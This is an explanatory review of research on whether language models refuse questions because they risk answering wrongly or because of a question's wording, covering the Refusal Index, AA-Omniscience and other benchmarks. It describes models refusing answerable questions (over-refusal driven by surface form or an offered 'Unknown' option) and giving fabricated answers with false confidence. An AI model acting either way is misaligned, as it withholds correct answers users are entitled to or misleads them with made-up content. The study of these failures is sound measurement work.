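# Whether a language model's refusals track the risk of error or the form of the question

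## What a refusal can and cannot say about the risk of error

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some questions, for instance because an answer could do harm or because the model would probably get it wrong. If a model declines when it is likely to be wrong, users can treat a refusal as a warning and an answer as mild reassurance. But a model could also decline because a question resembles those it learned to decline in training, regardless of how likely it is to answer correctly.

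In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ammonia, which any chemistry reference table gives, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The user then asks for the name of the first stationmaster at a small rural railway station. The chatbot gives a full name, with no sign of doubt, and the name is wrong. The chatbot may have refused the first question because the word "ammonia" made it resemble questions about dangerous chemicals, and answered the second because it resembled ordinary trivia. Two questions are too few to show what a model's refusals depend on in general, and finding that out requires some definitions.

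A refusal is a response that gives no answer to the question. Many research papers call this abstention, though some use the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and replies that decline but then guess anyway. The narrow sense is easier to work with because a doubtful answer still gives the user something to check. A hedge is wording that signals doubt about an answer, such as "I think" or "please check this". A firm answer contains no hedge. A fabrication is a firm answer whose content the model has made up. The literature usually calls this hallucination, but many papers use that word for every wrong answer, while *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reserves it for errors that come without suitable qualification.

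Factual risk is the probability that a model would answer a given question wrongly if it had to answer. It depends on both the model and the question. The stationmaster question is very risky for a model whose training text never mentioned the station, and much less risky for one that can search a railway archive. Risk is a probability because chatbots usually produce text by random sampling, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one try, wrongly on the next, and refuse on a third. Surface form is the set of features that can change without changing a question's correct answer or difficulty, such as wording, format, topic words and answer options. For example, asking for the boiling point of NH3 instead of ammonia changes the wording but keeps the same answer and barely changes the difficulty.

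### Grounds for refusing

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for refusing into three groups. First, the question may be ambiguous, incomplete or about something no one could know. Their examples include "What causes the symptoms?" and a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050. Second, the model may lack the knowledge, for example, of a little-known person's occupation. Third, an answer may conflict with human values such as safety, privacy and fairness.

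*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the same grounds with pairs of questions that differ in one slot. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is unclear because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. The model can't know the answer to a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* once an invented title replaces the real one. A request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan becomes harmful when the task is changed to picking the lock on a front door.

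Wen and colleagues also write the decision to refuse as a formula. For a question *x* and a candidate answer *y*, it uses three scores from 0 to 1: *a*(*x*) for how answerable the question is, *c*(*x*, *y*) for the model's confidence in its answer, and *h* for how well the question and answer accord with human values. The system refuses outright if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. For other values, the system's designer chooses how to combine the scores. The score closest to factual risk is *c*, but the system would refuse even with *c* at 1 if *h* were 0. A system that works as intended can therefore refuse a question when the risk of error is very low.

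This design is idealised, and a trained chatbot may not contain three separate scores. Itai and colleagues and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) report that different kinds of refusal partly share an internal representation.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) separates questions that nobody can answer from questions with a definite answer that the model lacks, such as those about obscure facts or events after its training data ends. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain why this distinction matters. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has no factual answer, so a model needs only reading comprehension to decline it. A model could identify such questions perfectly and still have no way to tell which ordinary factual questions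 it would get wrong.

One refusal can also have several grounds. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals into 16 categories, divided between those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. They gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive and let annotators give one refusal several labels. In their example, a user asks for a graphic image from a model that cannot produce images, so the request breaks the rules and is also beyond the model's abilities.

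A user sees only the wording of a refusal, which often hides the reason for it. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" could follow from any of the possible reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that 23% of the refusals gave no reason. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the share was 92%. Newer models mostly gave reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical one in 92% of its refusals. Such reasons are some help to the user, but all the prompts were harmful, so the study does not show how clearly the same models mark a refusal that stems from missing knowledge. A stated reason is also generated text and may not be accurate. Li and colleagues graded each response by what it did, because models often announced a refusal and then supplied the answer, or did the reverse.

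### Four outcomes

Suppose a question is acceptable to answer, so the only concern is whether the answer is correct. The model can then answer correctly, answer incorrectly, refuse a question it would have answered correctly, or refuse one it would have answered incorrectly.

| | Answer is, or would have been, right | Answer is, or would have been, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses** | Over-refusal: the user loses a correct answer | The user avoids an error |
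| **Model answers** | Correct answer | Error, and a fabrication if the model made up the content and gave it firmly |

The ammonia question belongs at the top left and the stationmaster question at the bottom right. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures over-refusal and overconfidence.

A refusal rate is the total of the top row, and we can't tell from it how that total divides between the two cells. Two models can each refuse a fifth of the questions in a test, even if one refuses only questions it would have got wrong and the other only questions it would have got right. A rise in the rate is just as hard to interpret because, as Pan and colleagues point out, an instruction to be cautious makes a model refuse more without making it any better at picking out the questions it would get wrong.

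The bottom row is easy to fill in by grading the model's answers against an answer key. The top row is harder because there is no answer to grade in a refusal. Pan and colleagues therefore run a forced-answer pass, in which they ask the refused questions again under instructions that rule out refusing, and grade the answers.

Many evaluations skip that step and rely on human labels. In Wen and colleagues' scheme, annotators decide in advance which questions a model should refuse, and refusing any other question counts as a mistake. This is reasonable for harmful or meaningless questions but can mislead for factual ones. The stationmaster question, for example, has an answer, so annotators would label it "answerable", and a model's refusal would count as a mistake even though it avoided an error.

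### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge a model's confidence signals by their calibration and their discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) explains that if a person or a model reports 75% confidence on many questions, calibration is ideal when 75% of those answers are correct. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. For refusals, the test is whether the model refuses riskier questions more often than safer ones.

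A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right. Hedges can fail in the same way. If a model adds "please check this" to every answer, the user has no reason to check one before another.

The property at issue here is discrimination, which is how well a model's tendency to refuse ranks questions by their risk of error. A refusal states no probability, so there is no figure to compare with a frequency. The nearest equivalent is to compare the overall refusal rate with the overall error rate, but the two can agree even if every refusal falls on a question the model would have got right. The overall refusal rate is also easy to change through instructions, while the ranking is much harder to improve. Pan and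 colleagues define perfect discrimination as the case where, for any two questions *i* and *j*, *w*ᵢ ≤ *w*ⱼ exactly when *r*ᵢ ≤ *r*ⱼ, where *r* is the probability that the model refuses a question and *w* is the probability that it gets the question wrong. Their Refusal Index measures how close a model comes to this.

When confidence scores discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers, using them to avoid errors also means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues estimated how many by simulation. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Published results for factual question answering mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In the simulation, a well-calibrated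 model got 25% of its answers wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the less confident answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%. These figures describe confidence scores that researchers extract from a model. The model's own refusals may not use the same information, so their discrimination may well be worse.

### Risk or form

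This suggests two hypotheses about refusals. On the risk hypothesis, a model is more likely to refuse a question when its risk of answering incorrectly is higher. On the form hypothesis, the probability of refusal depends on the question's surface form, and the model refuses questions that resemble those it learned to refuse. The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart in ordinary use because questions that look like ones to refuse are often also hard. Separating them requires varying either the risk of error or the form of the question while holding the other constant.

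One test is to change a question's difficulty while keeping its wording almost the same, for example by asking "Who wrote the novel…?" about a famous title and then about one that few people have read. If refusals track the risk of error, the model should decline the question about the obscure title more often. If they track form, it should treat both questions alike, since the template is the same. The opposite test is to reword a question without changing its difficulty, for example by replacing "NH3" with "ammonia". The refusal rate should stay the same if refusals track risk, but it should change if they track form and the new wording looks more or less like something to decline.

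Clean versions of these tests are hard to build. Seo and colleagues note that a random guesser has at least an even chance of being right on a question with two answer options, but almost none on an open question. Turning one into the other therefore changes the risk along with the format. Rephrasing a question can also change how often a model finds the right answer, so an experimenter has to measure the error rate for each version. Swapping titles has a similar weakness, because an unfamiliar title may look odd, and a model could respond to that.

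The hypotheses can also both be partly true, because some surface features do predict difficulty. If a model is weaker in history than in science, it is sensible for it to decline more history questions, even if it responds only to the topic. Seo and colleagues measured how well such features predict whether a model will answer correctly. They took sBERT, a text-processing model too small to hold much factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, would get right. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's answers or internal activity when it made its predictions. Across six question sets, it reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83, about as good as many of the confidence signals that Yona and colleagues reviewed.

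The highest question-only score came from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions on which LLaMA's success varied sharply by subject. A classifier that read LLaMA's internal activations scored only slightly higher, at 0.89. Seo and colleagues then rearranged the data so that no subject appeared in both training and test. The question-only score dropped to 0.58, close to guessing, and the score from LLaMA's activations dropped to 0.70. Some of the original predictability came from flawed answer keys rather than difficulty, because certain keys listed only one of several correct answers and the grading marked the others wrong.

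The experiment studied predictions of error, not refusals, but its result affects how we should interpret refusals. On a test like ParaRel, a model that refused questions based only on their subject could still do fairly well at separating the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right, and its refusals would be useful to anyone asking similar questions. A correlation between refusals and errors on a single test is therefore weak evidence that a model's refusals respond to its own chances of being wrong.

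## Measuring whether refusals fall on the questions a model would get wrong

The first thing to measure is the correlation between refusals and errors, although it does not show why a model refuses. An ordinary test run, with one response per question, is not enough to measure this correlation. Pan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) estimate it from two runs.

### Computing the Refusal Index

In the first run, the model may answer or refuse, and a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or refused. In the second run, the forced-answer pass, the model must answer the questions it refused. Each question then has two yes-or-no labels, one for whether the model refused it in the first run and one for whether the model's answer was wrong. The answer comes from the first run if the model gave one there, and otherwise from the second.

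Two hypothetical models illustrate how to calculate an index from the labels. Each receives 1,000 questions, refuses 300, and would get 480 right if it had to answer them all. They differ only in which questions they refuse.

| | Refused, would be wrong | Refused, would be right | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 240 | 60 | 280 | 420 | 60% |
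| **Model B** | 156 | 144 | 364 | 336 | 48% |

Model B would have been wrong on 52% of the questions it refused, which is also its error rate on the whole set. Its refusals were no better than random at picking out the questions it would get wrong, so refusing did not make its answers more reliable. Model A would have been wrong on 80% of the questions it refused, so it is more accurate on the questions it answered than it would have been on the whole set.

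Pan and colleagues turn such a table into a correlation by assuming that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for how hard it is for the model. In their model, the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) across questions, with correlation ρ. The language model refuses when the refusal score is above one threshold and gets the question wrong when the difficulty score is above another.

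We can calculate the two thresholds from the totals. Let *R* be the share of questions the model refuses, *E* the share it gets wrong when it has to answer everything, and Φ(*x*) the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*. The refusal threshold is Φ⁻¹(1 − *R*) and the error threshold is Φ⁻¹(1 − *E*). For both invented models, the refusal threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.70) ≈ 0.52 and the error threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.48) ≈ −0.05.

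Any value of ρ now predicts how the questions divide among the four cells. If *p* is the predicted share above both thresholds (refused, and wrong if forced), the other cells follow by subtraction:

- refused but would be right: *R* − *p*
- answered wrongly: *E* − *p*
- answered correctly: 1 − *R* − *E* + *p*

Pan and colleagues choose the ρ under which the observed counts are most likely. They multiply each cell's count by the logarithm of its predicted share, add the four products, and find the ρ that makes the sum largest. Since the thresholds already reproduce the totals, this is the ρ at which *p* equals the observed share. Model B's share is 0.156, exactly the 0.30 × 0.52 that two unrelated scores would produce, so its ρ is 0. Model A's share is 0.24, which the bell curve gives when ρ is about 0.585.

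The last step converts ρ to the Refusal Index, which Pan and colleagues define as Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation depends only on the order of the questions. For a bivariate normal distribution, it equals (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which gives model A an index of about 0.57 and model B an index of 0. A negative index would mean that a model tends to refuse the questions it would get right.

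The index measures how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, but not how many it refuses. If all 300 of a third model's refusals fell on questions it would have got wrong, its index would be 1, the maximum, but it would still give 220 wrong answers.

### Results for 16 models

Pan and colleagues applied the method to 16 models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, GPT-4.1, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Their main test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one indisputable answer. They also used PreciseWikiQA, which generates questions from Wikipedia, and three sets from FaithEval, which pair each question with a passage of text.

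To test whether the index would stay the same when a model became more or less willing to refuse, they wrote four versions of the first-run prompt. Each contained ten worked examples, of which none, one, four or six showed "unanswered" as the response. The wording of the instruction also varied. They then compared the index with older scores, including accuracy when attempted and the F-score. Accuracy when attempted is the share of correct answers among the questions the model answers. The F-score combines that figure with the share of correct answers among all questions, so a model loses points for refusing too much.

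For five models, Pan and colleagues report each score's standard deviation across the four prompts, divided by its mean. This ratio averaged 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.19 for accuracy when attempted and 0.22 for the F-score. A cautious prompt thus made the models refuse more often and answer more accurately when they did answer, without much improving their choice of what to refuse. However, the index varied by 0.23 for Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, and for one Qwen model it varied slightly more than accuracy when attempted.

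As a second check, Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and took the share of non-refusals as a direct estimate of the model's probability of answering. They then computed an AUROC using this probability in place of a confidence score. The correlation between this AUROC and the Refusal Index was 85%, the highest of any score they compared. The index gives similar information with at most two responses per question instead of 100.

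The SimpleQA results for seven of the models show how little the index has to do with the more familiar numbers.

| Model | Refusal rate | Correct when answering | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 20% | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 59% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
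| GLM-4.5 | 79% | 31% | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B were about equally accurate on the questions they answered, at about 58% and 59%. Working backwards through the formulas, we can estimate how they would have scored if forced to answer every question. Qwen3-235B would have got about 51% right, so its refusals raised its accuracy by only about 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 would have got only about a quarter right, and it reached 58% by refusing most of the questions and choosing well which ones to answer.

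Every model in the study had a positive index, but none came close to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest, at 0.52. The intervals are often too wide to rank models with similar indices with confidence. The interval given for Gemma-3-12B, −0.07 to 0.19, contains a mistake, because it excludes the model's index of 0.25.

More knowledgeable models were only slightly better at choosing what to refuse. Pan and colleagues found that differences in the share of correct answers account for about a quarter of the variation in the index (the paper gives R² as 0.235 in one place and 0.242 in another). They found no strong link between the index and model size or refusal rate either.

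The model's developer was a better predictor of the index. Both Claude models and all the Qwen models except Qwen3-235B had a higher index than expected from their accuracy, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models had a lower one. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and methods. That is plausible, but the study included only two models from most of these families and did not vary any model's training.

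The index also shouldn't be read as a fixed trait of a model, because a model that ranks well on one set of questions may rank lower on another. Pan and colleagues checked how consistently each of six scores ranked the models across eight settings, using a measure of agreement on which identical rankings score 1 and random ones about 0.25. The Refusal Index scored 0.47, the lowest of the six, while the F-score reached 0.90. Much of the F-score's consistency came from models keeping roughly the same accuracy and refusal rate from test to test. After Pan and colleagues statistically removed both influences, the F-score fell to 0.39 and the index stood at 0.49. The index therefore measures something that accuracy and refusal rates do not capture.

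Scores fell most when the models had a passage that did not settle the question. Five open models averaged 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA, which provides no passage, and 0.56 when the passage supported a false statement, such as that water freezes at 100°C. They averaged 0.32 when the answer had been removed from the passage and 0.24 when several documents contradicted each other.

The questions behind the last two figures have no correct answer to grade against, so Pan and colleagues mixed them in equal numbers with PreciseWikiQA questions and computed the index on the mixture. A low value therefore suggests that the models did not refuse the unanswerable half much more readily than the ordinary half. This may be because a passage on the right topic makes a question look answerable even when the answer is missing. Pan and colleagues likewise suspect that models rely too much on cues in the context.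 Mistral-Large was an exception, with an index of 0.52 on the passages that lacked an answer and 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA.

### Weak points of the method

The forced-answer pass removes the option to refuse, but it also changes the prompt, using different instructions and ten examples that all contain answers. If the new prompt makes a model guess carelessly, the refused questions will look harder than they are and the index will be too high. Pan and colleagues compared the prompts in pairs and found that a model's answers to the same question received the same grade more than 90% of the time. This suggests that changing the prompt has little effect on questions the model answered under both prompts. It is weaker evidence about the questions the model refused, since those have no first-run answer to compare with.

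Some models also refuse again in the forced run, and Pan and colleagues grade those refusals as wrong answers. They report that most models rarely do this, but it would not take many cases to distort the index. If model B repeats its refusal on 50 of its 300 refused questions, chosen at random, then 24 questions it would have got right now count as errors. Its index rises from 0 to about 0.12, as high as that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though its refusals are still unrelated to which questions it would get wrong.

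The four counts can't confirm the assumption of a bell curve, because once the totals are fixed, only one number in the table is free to vary, and one correlation is enough to match it exactly. Pan and colleagues found that the normal distribution fit better on average than three alternatives across all their models and prompts. This is weak support for the bell shape, because any family of curves flexible enough to reach the observed count will fit a given table equally well. The four prompts provide better support, because for most models they gave points close to a single curve of accuracy against refusal. The shape matters most when comparing models with very different refusal rates. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's table describes how it separated the 15% of questions it answered from the rest, while GPT-4.1's describes how it picked out the 6% it refused.

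Another assumption is that a model always refuses above the threshold and never below it. Random sampling makes refusals less consistent than that, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose a model's probability of refusing each question equals its probability of getting it wrong, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model ranks the questions perfectly, so its true index is 1. But if refusal and error are each drawn at random with that probability, a third of the questions are both refused and would be answered wrongly, compared with a quarter if refusals were unrelated to errors. From that difference, the two-run method estimates an index of about 0.48.

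A middling index can therefore mean that a model ranks questions poorly by risk of error, or that it ranks them well but refuses erratically from one sample to the next. Qwen3-32B may do the latter. Its index on SimpleQA was 0.34, but on a mixed set of factual questions, its refusal frequency over many samples separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong with an AUROC above 0.91. Because the two results come from different questions, they don't establish which explanation is correct. Erratic refusals are a poor warning of error for a user who sees only one response.

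A model that refuses by subject alone can still have a high index. Suppose the 1,000 questions are half history and half science, and a model would get 80% of the history questions wrong but only 24% of the science questions. It never refuses a science question, and it refuses 60% of the history questions at random. It therefore refuses 300 questions, 240 of which it would have gotten wrong. This gives it the same table as model A and the same index of 0.57, although its refusals within history are unrelated to which questions it would get wrong.

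Computing the index separately within each subject would expose this shortcut, but not a model that reacts to unusual names, long questions or some other feature that nobody thought to group the questions by. Pan and colleagues designed the index for short factual questions and warn that it may not carry over to safety-based refusals. They also found that it needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to give an equally stable figure.

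### Scores without a forced-answer pass

Pan and colleagues tested no model from 2026. The closest test for current models is AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model sorts the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*).

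From these counts, Jackson and colleagues compute an index and a hallucination rate:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and scores a refusal as zero. Jackson and colleagues chose the penalty because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get right. It counts every incorrect answer, whether or not the model made something up. For example, a model that gets 68% of all questions right and has a 59% hallucination rate answers 19% of all questions incorrectly.

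Neither formula uses forced answers to the questions a model refused. The hallucination rate counts every refusal in a model's favor, even when the model would have answered correctly. The table below shows how this affects the invented models' scores. Model B still refuses at random, and only the number of refusals changes.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index | Refusal Index |
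|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A, refuses 300** | 42% | 48% | 14 | 0.57 |
| **Model B, refuses none** | 48% | 100% | −4 | not defined |
| **Model B, refuses 300** | 34% | 55% | −3 | 0 |
| **Model B, refuses 600** | 19% | 26% | −2 | 0 |

With 600 random refusals, model B has a much lower hallucination rate than model A, even though model A is far better at selecting which questions to refuse. Model B's random refusals also lower its accuracy, so the two figures need to be read together. The Omniscience Index correctly ranks model A higher, but model B's score still rises slightly as it refuses more. Random refusals raise the score of any model that would get fewer than half the questions right, because on average they avoid more in penalties than they give up in points. At the index's launch in November 2025, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the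 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no model came close to refusing everything, since even the model that refused most attempted 42% of the questions.

The first results showed that a model can know more than others and still be less willing to refuse. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of the questions right, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, at 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero.

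Scores have risen a lot since then, even though the test has become harder. Artificial Analysis relaunched it in October 2026 without the questions that most models could already answer, and renamed the index the net score. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

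Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives hallucination rates for two newer OpenAI models: 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test, but when it does not answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

The formulas can be used to estimate how many questions the leading models got right and wrong. The net score is accuracy minus the share of all questions answered wrongly, and that share is the hallucination rate times the share the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% correct and 5% wrong, and refused or was only partially correct on 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68% correct and 22% wrong, and refused or was only partially correct on 10%. Gemini's net score is eight points higher, but Fable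 5.1 gave more right answers as well as more than four times as many wrong ones.

Gemini 4 Carbon's refusals are very unlikely to be random. Leaving partial answers aside, it was right about 93% of the time when it answered. If it had refused at random, it would also know the answer to about 93% of the questions it declined, but no model on the leaderboard gets more than 68% of the test right. This doesn't establish that it is better at recognising what it does not know, because the scores don't show how many correct answers it withheld. Its low hallucination rate involved a considerable loss of correct answers if it would have got a third of its refused questions right, but only a small loss if it would have got almost none right. Measuring that loss would require a forced-answer pass, in which the model has to answer every question.

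Changes between versions of a model are ambiguous for the same reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder attributes the increase to the newer model answering more often when uncertain. A model can do that by lowering its threshold for answering, without getting worse at ranking questions by risk.

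*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the public database Wikidata, raises the same problem with smaller models. It asked 25 models for a short overview of randomly chosen people, places and things, including three specific facts about each. Software first checked whether the response described the right subject. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each passed this check on 38.80% of the questions. Llama failed it on 30.00% and refused 31.20%, while Gemma failed it on 58.67% and refused only 2.53%.

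Robertson and colleagues take the equal pass rates as a sign that the two models know about the same amount, and conclude that Llama's refusals prevented errors. That follows only if Llama would have failed on nearly every question it refused. The published figures are also consistent with Llama refusing at random, in which case it would have passed on about 56% of the questions if forced to answer, and would be the more knowledgeable model.

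KGHaluBench's scoring also favours refusal, because a refusal earns one point while an answer can earn up to three for correct facts. A model that refused every question would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models tested. Robertson and colleagues warn about excessive refusal, citing GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half the questions.

By contrast, HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues published in 2025, classes refusals on its PreciseWikiQA questions as false. The questions come from Wikipedia, which the models have presumably all seen in training, so the benchmark assumes they should know the answers. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024, had a false refusal rate of 56.77%. But a model may not remember a page it saw in training. When Pan and colleagues ran a forced-answer pass on questions of the same type, the smaller Llama-3.1-70B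 had a Refusal Index of 0.52, so its refusals fell disproportionately on questions it would have got wrong. If the larger model behaved similarly, many of its "false" refusals prevented wrong answers.

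## Changing the wording while the difficulty stays fixed

A model that refuses based on a question's subject can have a high Refusal Index simply because some subjects are harder for it than others. An experiment has to vary the risk of error and the form of the question separately to show whether refusals depend on one or the other.

### The ideal experiment

The experimenter would choose questions that range from easy to hard for the model and write a plain and an alarming version of each, with the same correct answer. The model would respond to each version many times with refusal allowed, to estimate *r*, its probability of refusing, and many times in a forced-answer pass, to estimate *w*, its probability of error. The invented refusal rates below show how three models might behave.

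| | Easy, plain | Easy, alarming | Hard, plain | Hard, alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responds only to risk** | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| **Responds only to form** | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| **Responds to both** | 5% | 19% | 39% | 74% |

Real questions don't divide neatly into easy and hard, so the experimenter would fit a logistic regression, which relates the odds of refusal to the wording and the risk together:

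log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) = *a* + *bF* + *cw*

*F* is 0 for the plain wording and 1 for the alarming one. If *b* is not zero, the wording changes the refusal rate even when the risk of error is the same. If *c* is above zero, the model refuses riskier questions more often when the wording is the same. If *c* is 4, the odds of refusal are about seven times as high at a 75% risk of error as at a 25% risk. A positive *c* could still come from a shortcut such as refusing by subject, though this is less likely if the questions share a subject and a template.

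The forced answers used to measure errors must come from the same wording as the refusals. Suppose the alarming version of a question raises the refusal rate from 10% to 30%, but also raises the error rate from 20% to 50%. An experimenter who measured errors only on the plain version would attribute the whole increase in refusals to form, although the risk of error rose too.

Each question needs repeated forced answers because a single answer can only put *w* at 0 or 1. The noise in such a rough estimate pulls *c* towards zero, and if the alarming versions are also riskier, the regression attributes part of the effect of risk to form. Twenty responses to one question are not independent, so *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biology prompts, groups responses by prompt when calculating the uncertainty of its estimates.

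Published experiments usually lack some of these parts. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 older open models on three classification tasks in nine phrasings, and told the models to take on one of 15 personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the time with a persona and never without one. The texts were the same, so this looks like an effect of form. However, a persona might change which rating is correct, and the study did not estimate how often the models would have been wrong.

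### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that models often refuse because the prompt offers them a way to do so. Their main test used 1,000 logic questions, each giving the model some facts and a conclusion to judge true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of computer-generated puzzles that take 1 to 20 steps to solve, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. Every question had a definite answer. Ling and colleagues asked each question once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with "Unknown" added.

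Ling and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Adding the "Unknown" option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, from about 79% to 60%, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where accuracy fell from 62% to 23% and the model chose "Unknown" 69% of the time. The exact figures may not hold for the public versions of these models, because a partner company supplied the versions tested and Ling and colleagues warn that these perform very differently from the public ones.

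The same change had little effect on answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine, reasoning and general knowledge. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

Ling and colleagues then varied the details of the true/false prompt. Labelling the options A, B and C changed the refusal rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to a different position changed it by at most 4.1. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Replacing it with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's response described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

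Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself causes the refusals, whatever word it contains. But the question in the random-word prompts was still whether the conclusion was true, false or *undetermined*, so a model could work out what the third label stood for. The experiment shows that models can infer the role of an odd label, but not that they would choose a label with no apparent meaning.

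This also complicates the comparison with multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice prompts included "Unknown" as a fifth option, but no statement that an answer might be undetermined. The logic prompts included that statement, and in a logic exercise "undetermined" is a normal answer meaning that the facts don't settle the matter. A model that chooses it may be answering the exercise incorrectly rather than declining to answer.

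### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues asked the refused questions again without the "Unknown" option to check whether the models could answer them. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models either knew the answer or guessed at random, the share *α* that they knew satisfies *α* + (1 − *α*)/2 = 0.66, which makes *α* about 32%. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, no better than chance, to 83.4% for the best combination of model and question set.

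The second request came in a follow-up message that told the model to pay more attention and stated that the question could be reasoned out. This gave the model another attempt and revealed that "Unknown" was wrong, so accuracy may have been higher than if the model had been forced to answer on the first try.

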